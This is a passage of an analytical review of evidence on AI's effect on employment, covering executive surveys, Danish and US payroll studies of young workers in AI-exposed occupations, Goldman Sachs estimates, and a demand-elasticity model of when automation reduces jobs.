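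The employment shortfall came entirely from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired less rather than laying people off. Adopters were 25 per cent below trend in occupations with high AI exposure and 7 per cent below in other occupations. These firms employ too few people for the effect to show up in total Danish employment.

This method can mistake an ordinary slowdown for an effect of AI if a firm adopts AI during an unusually good year. But a general slowdown would not obviously hit AI-exposed occupations so much harder, so the Danish result is difficult to dismiss. The result also conflicts with the American survey answers, in which large firms expected cuts and small ones expected to grow. The Danish economists separated firms by whether they used AI, while the American study separated them by how much they spent on it. Many Danish adopters may have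 been light users, but light users in the American study did not shrink, so this difference can explain only part of the conflict.

### Adoption and cost since the spring

In March 2026 John Graham, one of the economists behind the Duke survey, said the productivity gains executives were seeing were more hoped for than realised, according to Fortune (2026). Executives in the survey estimated larger productivity gains from AI than their revenue and employment figures implied. Revenue may take time to catch up, as it did with earlier technologies.

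Spending in the spring was also uneven. Barrero and colleagues found that American firms planned to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, about 50 per cent more than in 2025. More than half planned to spend $200 or less, so a few very large budgets account for most of the average.

Since then more firms have started to use AI, though often lightly. In New York, 61 per cent of service firms were using it in August 2026, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, but at the median firm using it, only 17 per cent of workers did. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7 per cent of businesses in Canada still had no plans to use it. In November economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that use was "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). They also warned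 that white-collar workers might face something like the "China shock", when competition from Chinese imports wiped out many American factory jobs.

Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports the most recent results, from a revised version of the international survey. 78 per cent of firms used AI, up from 69 per cent in the first version, and the net effect on jobs over three years was still close to zero. More than 40 per cent of firms expected AI to raise or lower their employment, up from 37 per cent. The researchers had planned to add four countries, so some of these increases may come from a different mix of firms.

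Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question and the sample. The Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of American businesses used it last winter, while the executive survey put the share at 78 per cent. The Census figure gives small and large businesses equal weight, and rises to 32 per cent when larger employers count for more. The executive survey also asked respondents to choose from a list of specific technologies, which may have reminded them of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

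The firms that use AI most now spend far more on it than the heavy adopters in the payments study did. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports monthly spending per employee of $7,450 for the top 1 per cent of firms, $611 for the top 10 per cent and $11.38 for the median firm. The highest figure comes to about $89,000 a year, as much as many salaries, though Ramp says it is still a fraction of these firms' payroll. Costs are also becoming harder to predict, as more of the spending on AI features inside other software goes to products that charge by use rather than a fixed price per employee. Those products' share rose from 24 to 36 per cent in a year, according to TechInformed.

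High AI prices could protect some jobs, because a manager will not replace a worker with software that costs more. They could also threaten jobs at companies that cut wages to pay for AI, as Meta and Atlassian partly did. The payments study cannot show which effect is larger, because its heavy adopters started out spending about $34 per employee a month.

### Surveys compared with layoff announcements

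The job losses in the surveys and the announcements are not far apart in total, although the two sources seem to contradict each other. American executives reported an average loss of 0.09 per cent over three years, which equals about 120,000 jobs when applied to the country's roughly 135 million private-sector employees. Employers attributed about 72,000 announced cuts to AI from 2023 to 2025. Both numbers are so small compared with the workforce that a survey could easily miss the difference between them.

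The financial executives expected about 502,000 job losses in 2026, more than the 142,393 cuts that employers had attributed to AI by the end of November. If American firms, like the British ones, make about two-thirds of the reduction by hiring less, about 167,000 jobs would be lost through people leaving, some of them voluntarily. That is close to the announced total, but partly by coincidence, because some of the cuts announced in 2026 will happen years later.

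The two kinds of evidence give different impressions of how common AI layoffs are, partly because technology companies make so many of the announcements. In October 2025 Goldman Sachs asked its bankers about their clients and found that 11 per cent of the clients were cutting jobs because of AI, compared with 31 per cent of those in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune (2025).

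Surveys do not remove the problem of attribution, because executives and workers can honestly be wrong about why a job was cut. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults in which about 3 per cent reported losing a job because of AI and 6 per cent reported moving into roles that AI created. Three per cent of private-sector employees would be about 4 million people, many times more than either the executives or the announcements suggest. The 3 per cent figure rests on fewer than 40 people, and AI washing may have inflated it. But the poll also left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still unemployed.

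## Payroll records and national labour statistics

Payroll records and official statistics count workers but do not record why a job disappeared. By mid-2026 they showed no fall in total US employment that AI could explain, and no sharp rise in unemployment. But employment had weakened among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this was due to AI.

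### How economists compare occupations

Most studies compare occupations because nobody can observe how many people would have jobs if AI did not exist. Economists score each occupation's exposure to AI and sort them into groups by score, often fifths. They track employment in each group from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to the latest month for which they have data.

One widely used score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They rated the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, partly with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-4. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software. In its simplest form, the score is

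exposure = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks.

An occupation with ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed and two need extra software, scores (4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Other scores measure what people already use AI for. Anthropic, for example, publishes the share of questions to its model Claude that relate to each task.

The comparison subtracts one growth rate from the other, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If employment grows by 2 per cent in exposed occupations and by 6 per cent in the others, the estimated effect of AI is minus 4 percentage points. This assumes that employment in exposed occupations would also have grown by 6 per cent without AI.

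That is a strong assumption for the years after 2022, because other changes also affected office work, which is the work most exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many office workers had started working from home. Economists therefore check whether the groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, and adjust for other features of each occupation, such as its sensitivity to interest rates. They can also compare junior workers with experienced workers in the same occupations, who face the same interest rates.

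### Total employment and unemployment

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks the share of American workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. In October 2025 the think tank Brookings, whose researchers worked on the project, reported that these shares had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

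The lab reached the same conclusion in an update with data up to March 2026, Rogelberg reports. It found no significant change in how fast the mix was shifting or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Its director, Martha Gimbel, said there did not seem to be "major macroeconomic effects".

These measures could easily miss a problem for beginners. If companies keep their senior programmers and stop hiring junior ones, the share of programmers in the workforce hardly changes at first. The official household survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted in any exposure group.

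The second weakness also affects a comparison in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The difference is too small to show that exposed work is safer. But if AI had put large numbers of experienced office workers out of work, unemployment should have risen much more in the most exposed group.

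Moder and Pommer (2026), economists at the European Central Bank, found a bigger difference when they looked at American employment rather than unemployment. In *AI and the US labour market*, they sorted occupations by the risk that AI would replace workers rather than help them. From 2019 to 2025, employment fell by more than 4 per cent in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design and economics, and grew by 13 per cent in low-risk ones, such as electrical work and high-school teaching. After they adjusted for industry trends, the gap was about 15 percentage points.

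Moder and Pommer still judged the effect on total employment to be muted, because growth elsewhere more than made up for the decline in high-risk jobs. The share of Americans in those jobs fell only from 35 to 33 per cent. They concluded that AI had already moved jobs from some occupations to others, but their method cannot support so strong a claim, because they started counting in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and did not measure whether employers used AI. The gap between high-risk and other occupations did widen faster after late 2022, but higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have caused this.

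### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month.

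They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their main result follows from those two numbers:

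1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure. The earlier figure of 13 per cent that news reports often quote came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events at each firm. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

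The 19 per cent figure is a gap between young people's employment in exposed occupations and in others, not a loss of 19 per cent of jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the numbers change to 90 and 110. The gap is then 18 per cent, although nobody is out of work. Something similar seems to have happened in the ADP sample, where the total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent. Still, employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent, so the young missed out on that growth.

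The gap came from hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did not become more likely to quit or be laid off, and their departure rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. This may not hold everywhere, since a study of unemployment claims in California found some signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed work.

Slower hiring can shrink a young age group quickly. A hypothetical company has 400 employees aged 22 to 25, 100 of each age. Every year the oldest 100 turn 26 and the company hires 100 people aged 22. If it starts hiring only 80 a year, the group will shrink to 380 after one year and 320 after four, a fall of 20 per cent with no layoffs and no change yet in the number of older employees. If hiring stays low, the gap should slowly spread to people in their late twenties. There are hints of this in the main ADP sample, where employment at ages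 26 to 30 grew about 7 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In a second sample, which follows firms from 2018, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence that AI helped cause the fall in young workers' employment comes from data on how people use Claude. Anthropic separates conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to do the task. An occupation one standard deviation above average on this measure (roughly the top sixth) had about 10 per cent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25. Heavy use of Claude for help with tasks was not associated with lower growth. High interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, but the data cover the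 users of only one company's AI.

### Other explanations for the gap

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. According to Brookings, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. AI models could do very little office work then. According to SIEPR's review, once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other causes, the decline among young workers was not noticeable until 2024. By then AI was much better and more companies used it, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

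Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answered the point about interest rates in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and again in August. The occupations that interest rates hit hardest, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points less after adjusting for interest rates. But the economists used other researchers' estimates of sensitivity to interest rates, which are based on events before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. These estimates may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

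Over-hiring by technology companies explains little of the gap, which hardly changed when the economists left out computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. A wider pandemic boom in office work explains more. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss could be the end of the boom, but the decline continued for more than three years after the exposed occupations returned to their 2018–19 position.

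Education is the most serious problem. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so anything that hurts graduates in general will look like an effect of AI. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and they could no longer rule out zero.

Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, which a general downturn for graduates cannot explain. An effect of 9 to 18 points seems a fair reading of these estimates, provided the ADP sample represents the country.

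ADP's payroll records may not represent the American labour market as a whole. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The economists also follow the same firms throughout, which leaves out start-ups that may be hiring some of the young people the older firms no longer take. In the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, and could be zero. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13 points.

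The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights its 2024 survey, which may explain some of the difference. The youth gap looks real in the office industries where most people would expect AI to have an effect first, but the evidence does not support applying the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans.

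ADP is also a corporate member of the Stanford laboratory that produced the study. It could review the paper only to protect confidential information.

### Firms that adopted AI

An exposure score shows what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a particular employer uses it. Economists can get closer to the cause by comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of Danish workers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and journalism. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

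By December 2024, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed either. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks in their job, and some took on new tasks such as checking what the AI had written.

Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the decline. Young workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points since October 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that employers' encouragement of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of this, less than a quarter.

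The comparison has two weaknesses. At workplaces that did nothing to encourage chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them anyway, which makes the two groups of workplaces more alike and any effect harder to see. A company that has not adopted AI might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, and it would still count as a non-adopter. The records also end in 2024. The Danish central bank's study, which runs to late 2025, found lower employment at small firms that had adopted AI.

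In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used online résumés and job advertisements to study junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. They found that fewer people were entering junior roles, which agrees with the ADP evidence. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people with generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is a good guide to who uses chatbots, because a firm can give all its staff ChatGPT without mentioning it in an advertisement.

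A survey by Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that euro-area firms that used AI were no more likely to cut staff than other firms. The European evidence as a whole makes it hard to argue that adopting a chatbot normally leads an employer to cut staff. It does not show whether American companies, which have invested more in AI, behave differently.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate of monthly losses

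In April 2026 economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had reduced US employment growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. They estimated that AI had removed about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaced workers and added about 9,000 where it made them more useful (Fortune, 2026).

Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent of a labour force of roughly 170 million. The monthly figure is about 1 per cent of ordinary monthly layoffs. But the annual figure is large compared with recent job growth. According to Rogelberg, official revisions had cut the number of jobs the United States added in 2025 to 181,000. If Goldman's estimate is right, AI may have roughly halved job growth, although the estimate and the job growth figure cover periods that only partly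 overlap.

The bank itself says in *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) that the true loss was probably smaller. The estimate did not fully count the people hired to build data centres, or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. It also depends on scores for how far AI can replace or assist each occupation. If exposed occupations shrank because of remote work or high interest rates, some of those losses could be counted in the AI total.

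At the end of May, Goldman lowered its estimate of net job losses from AI to about 11,000 a month, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The main reason was that data-centre construction was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. Without those construction jobs, the estimate would be about 20,000 jobs lost a month, more than Goldman had estimated in April.

By early December, Goldman Sachs counted 319,000 construction jobs from data centres, against 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The comparison makes AI's effect on jobs look better than it is, because the layoff figure leaves out people whom companies did not hire. Most of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketing assistants can take work as electricians.

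### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Sample and period | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab, in Rogelberg | US household survey, to March 2026 | No significant change in occupational mix or length of unemployment | Misses a shift from junior to senior staff within an occupation |
| SIEPR | US household survey, 2022 to 2026 | Unemployment up 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth, 0.85 in the least | Graduates who have never worked belong to no group |
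| Moder and Pommer | US occupations, 2019 to 2025 | High-risk occupations grew about 15 points less than low-risk ones | Starts before ChatGPT and does not measure AI use |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, to December 2024 | Average effects on pay and hours no larger than 2% | Ends early, and many workers at non-adopting workplaces used chatbots |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees, to June 2026 | 19% gap at ages 22 to 25 | Estimate halves after adjusting for education, and is much smaller in census data |
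| Goldman Sachs, in Lichtenberg | US employment, estimate of May 2026 | About 11,000 fewer jobs a month, down from 16,000 in the April estimate | Relies on scores, and offsets losses with temporary construction jobs |

Many of these results are compatible. Suppose a country has 160 million jobs, and a group of young office workers holds 2 per cent of them, or 3.2 million. If the group loses 15 per cent of its jobs, that is a loss of 480,000, or 0.3 per cent of total employment. This would badly hurt people starting a career in those occupations. But if employment in the rest of the economy grew by 1 per cent over the same period, total employment would still rise by almost 0.7 per cent.

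The effect on the unemployment rate would be even smaller. If half of the 480,000 found other work or stayed at university, the other 240,000 would add about 0.14 percentage points to the rate, which an ordinary slowdown could easily hide. Household survey samples include too few people of any one age and occupation to give steady estimates for the affected group alone.

The choice of exposure score explains some of the disagreement. An ordinary score rates a computer programmer and a computer science teacher as equally exposed. Moder and Pommer's score puts the programmer at greater risk, because a teacher is more likely to use AI as an aid. But the choice of score probably matters less than which workers are studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures and still found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Brookings reports that Sarah Eckhardt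 and Nathan Goldschlag, who studied workers of all ages, also tried several measures and generally still found that unemployment had risen less in exposed work.

Some of the disagreement is real. The ADP and census figures for young workers differ by 11 points even though they cover the same ages and period, so averages cannot explain the gap. Averages also cannot explain why Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use kept as many young workers as those that did not.

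### The US labour market in late 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.2 per cent in June 2026, but mostly because 507,000 people stopped looking for work, according to the Miami Herald. In November Goldman Sachs expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies hire and lay off few people, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Whatever its cause, such a market is hard on people without jobs, including new graduates.

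SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. That rise is about twice the increase since 2022 among either the workers most exposed to AI or those least exposed. It fits the ADP evidence on hiring, but a general hiring slowdown could also have caused it. A general slowdown explains the ADP gap less well, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree.

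Job advertisements are more encouraging. Advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026, according to Indeed figures cited by SIEPR. This may be a partial recovery, since advertisements in exposed occupations had fallen sharply before that. The figures also do not separate junior from senior posts, so companies could be advertising for experienced developers while still turning beginners away.

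In August, Goldman's analysts saw AI's effect on hiring only in "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October they thought it had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). In their latest report, early-career technology workers had a higher unemployment rate than the industry average. In late May they had found that young technology workers' unemployment was back in line with their colleagues', so this measure seems to change quickly.

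The damage may extend beyond young workers. Among workers who lose their jobs to technology, those aged 35 and over take about five weeks longer to find another, according to Goldman research in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is compatible with stable employment among experienced workers, since few of them may be losing their jobs, even if those who do could be badly affected.

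Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025, and took this as a sign that AI was starting to bring economic benefits. The economist Torsten Slok disagreed, writing that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Fast productivity growth would not establish whether AI was eliminating jobs, because output per hour also rises when companies get through a slow period without replacing people who leave, and when the economy shifts towards industries that produce more per worker.

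If productivity grows faster than pay, labour's share of national income falls even when nobody loses a job. Pay records contain only faint signs that AI is having this effect. In the ADP sample, among people who stayed with the same employer, real base salaries grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, but the differences were small and not specific to the young. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on hourly wages between 2019 and 2025. A fall in labour's share could have many causes, so it would be weak evidence about AI unless pay had lagged most in exposed work.

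### Altman's claim about entry-level jobs

In Sydney, Altman did not say how many entry-level white-collar jobs he had expected AI to eliminate by then. A rough test of his expectation is whether AI had eliminated a large share of them by May 2026.

In the ADP data, which probably exaggerate the national trend, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was about 11 per cent lower in June 2026 than when ChatGPT came out. Even if AI caused the whole fall, it is far smaller than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei had warned about. The comparison is not exact, because the ADP group includes receptionists and bank tellers as well as junior analysts, and leaves out people who start their careers after 25. Neither difference is likely to explain the gap between 11 and 50 per cent.

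Altman was therefore right about the scale of the losses, but "eliminated" is a poor word for them, because employers mostly kept the junior staff they had and hired fewer new ones. The gap was still growing when he spoke. In a June survey by GMAC, an association of business schools, one in three employers said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring, the Miami Herald reports. An employer could give that answer after replacing a single role, so the survey does not measure how many jobs were involved.

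The payroll data fit Huang's account less well. The gap for young workers had already reached 15 per cent by July 2025, about four months before he thinks AI became useful. Either AI was affecting hiring before Huang's date, or something else caused most of the gap up to then. The education and interest-rate evidence is consistent with either explanation.

Altman's explanation, that jobs had survived because people want to deal with people, does not fit the ADP data well either. Customer service consists largely of dealing with people, yet it is among the occupations where young workers have lost the most ground, while older workers have held steady or gained. Experience seems to have protected workers better than human contact did. On *Hard Fork* in June 2025, Altman expected entry-level workers to do best because they were the most fluent with AI, but they have done worst in the ADP data.

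## Economic theory: when automating tasks reduces jobs

Huang bases his optimism on a distinction between a job's purpose and its tasks. "The job of a person has a purpose, and that purpose has many tasks," he told start-up founders in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A radiologist, for example, reads scans but also consults other doctors and monitors patients. If AI takes over the reading, the hospital still needs someone to do the rest.

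This explains why an occupation can outlast its main task, but not how many people it will employ. The purpose of farming is still to feed people, yet its share of the American workforce has fallen from 40 per cent to 2 per cent, according to figures from the analyst Tom Lee cited in *'Humans could go the way of horses'* (Edwards, 2026).

### Displacement, lower prices and new tasks

Economists distinguish three effects of new technology on demand for labour. First, when a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it. Second, automation cuts costs, so prices fall, customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Third, new technology creates new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their model, automation by itself can raise or lower demand for labour, but new tasks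 in which people have an advantage over machines always raise it.

The first effect can be the stronger one. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises the same two economists' later study of industrial robots in American local labour markets. The study found that one extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

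The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that when automation removes the simple parts of an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so less expert workers drop out and those who stay earn more. When it removes the hardest parts, more people can do the job, which tends to hold pay down. Huang's radiologists and engineers lose the simple tasks, but they are favorable examples because they were already experts. A junior analyst whose simple tasks are automated may never get the chance to develop that expertise.

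### Jevons paradox

In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that the extra demand outweighed the savings.

The argument about AI applies the same reasoning to human labour instead of coal. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer whom AI makes ten times as productive. Legal services become cheaper, more people and businesses buy them, and the world may end up with more lawyers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this the "Jevons employment effect".

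Jevons described what happened to coal, and nothing guarantees the same result for lawyers. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

### The employment model

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, sets out the relationship in a few lines. Suppose an industry employs L workers, and each produces A units, so that output is A × L. If labour is the only cost and companies compete, the price falls to the labour cost of one unit:

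price = wage ÷ A.

Output has to equal the quantity that customers want at that price, so

L = quantity demanded ÷ A.

If the elasticity of demand is a constant, e, and each worker's output rises by a factor A, the price falls by the same factor and sales rise by A^e. Dividing by A gives the change in employment:

employment changes by a factor of A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1).

Above an elasticity of 1, employment grows. Below 1, it shrinks.

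In May 2026, Amodei gave the example of a job that AI automates by 90 per cent. If the automated part takes no human time, each worker can do ten times as much, so A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. In an industry with 100 lawyers, if e = 0.5, clients buy about 3.2 times as much legal work at a tenth of the price, and the industry needs 32 lawyers. If e = 1, they buy ten times as much, and all 100 keep their jobs. If e = 1.5, they buy almost 32 times as much, and the industry needs 316.

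Amodei expected the remaining 10 per cent to fill people's time. This is the middle case, which requires customers to want ten times as much of whatever the workers produce, and he offered no evidence that they would.

Automating 90 per cent of a job can raise A to 10 at most, because people still do the other 10 per cent. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest component limits the speed of the whole system. If checking the AI's work takes 15 per cent of the time the job used to take, people still work 25 per cent of the old hours, and A is only 4. Employment then falls to half its old level if e = 0.5 and doubles if e = 1.5, so the possible job losses and gains are both smaller than when A is 10.

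### What the model assumes

The model assumes that wages stay fixed, AI is free, companies pass the whole saving on to customers, and there are no other costs such as rent. These assumptions strongly favour the optimists. Suppose a piece of work used to cost $100, and AI cuts the labour in it by 90 per cent. The table shows employment as a share of its old level when each assumption fails on its own, and the elasticity that would leave employment unchanged.

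| Case | New price | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | $10 | 32% | 100% | 316% | 1.0 |
| AI costs $15 per piece of work | $25 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Rent and other costs were $40 of the $100 | $46 | 15% | 22% | 32% | 3.0 |
| The company keeps half the saving | $55 | 13% | 18% | 25% | 3.9 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, employment triples in the first row and falls by three-quarters in the last. Customers respond to the price they pay, and in the last three rows that price falls much less than the amount of labour. The popular rule that jobs grow whenever demand is elastic therefore holds only in the simplest case.

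The model leaves out some effects that favour workers. Wages can fall when demand for an occupation drops, and employers then keep more people, though at lower pay. Customers may also buy more because the work is better or faster. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which every task affects the value of the whole. Automating one task gives the worker more time to do the others well, which makes those tasks more valuable. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can think harder about strategy. Labour income can rise under this kind of partial automation, and exposure scores that only add up automatable tasks will overstate job losses.

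The model also covers one industry at a time. When e = 0.5, clients spend only 32 per cent of what they used to spend on legal work, and they can spend the other 68 per cent on something else, which creates jobs elsewhere. When e = 1.5, much of the extra money spent on lawyers has to come from other purchases. So inelastic demand in one industry leads to mass unemployment only if the displaced workers also fail to get the jobs created elsewhere, either because they can't move quickly enough or because AI does those jobs too.

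### Where the optimistic argument fails

Demand may be inelastic, and even highly elastic demand tends not to stay that way. Bessen estimated the elasticity for three American industries in the first and last years of his data, by which time all three had passed their peak employment:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
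| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, many people owned few clothes, so they bought more as prices fell. Once they had enough clothes and curtains, lower prices no longer led them to buy more. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton rose almost 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more workers. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 by 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s. The Jevons effect that had created mill jobs took more than a century to fade. If AI cuts the price of office work by 90 per cent within a few years, an industry could go through both the growth and the decline in jobs within one worker's career.

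AI may also learn to do the remaining 10 per cent. With e = 1.5 and free AI, employment triples when AI automates 90 per cent of a job and rises tenfold at 99 per cent, because A is then 100. At 100 per cent it drops to zero, because meeting demand no longer requires any workers, however much demand grows. Growing employment in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that it is safe. Bessen found that of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had largely eliminated only one, elevator operator. In 2018 he expected most automation to remain partial for another 10 or 20 years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks. AI has since become much more capable, so that part of his forecast needs new justification.

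New tasks do not protect jobs if AI takes those tasks too. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a simulation in which companies can fill any new position with either a person or an AI worker. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple model predicts more jobs. Companies at this elasticity cannot grow enough to place all the available AI workers in new positions, so they use some to replace existing staff. About 60 per cent of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring, much as the British firms in the executive survey expected. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points only at an elasticity of 4, and to 0.3 points at 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case, so the difference is whether companies grow fast enough to keep their human staff too. These thresholds come from an artificial labour market and are not estimates for a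 real one.

Another simulation, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), varies how strongly new human tasks offset automation. Labour's share of national income levels off at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation and about 40 per cent if none appear. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption about future tasks, which no current data can settle.

Finally, jobs may change faster than workers can retrain. Amodei himself said that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies", and that straining the economy more than usual could cause "big disruption". Even if the new jobs eventually outnumber the old ones, they would come too late for a 50-year-old claims handler if they took 15 years to appear.

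*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why companies might automate too fast even when it hurts them all. Suppose a displaced worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000, and she used to spend all of it on the products of 20 similar companies. Together they lose $10,000 of sales, but the company that replaced her loses only $500, so it has little reason not to automate. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, companies would instead automate too little. The paper accepts that data centres and energy projects are creating some such jobs. But displaced workers in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, and it finds little evidence yet that AI will be different.

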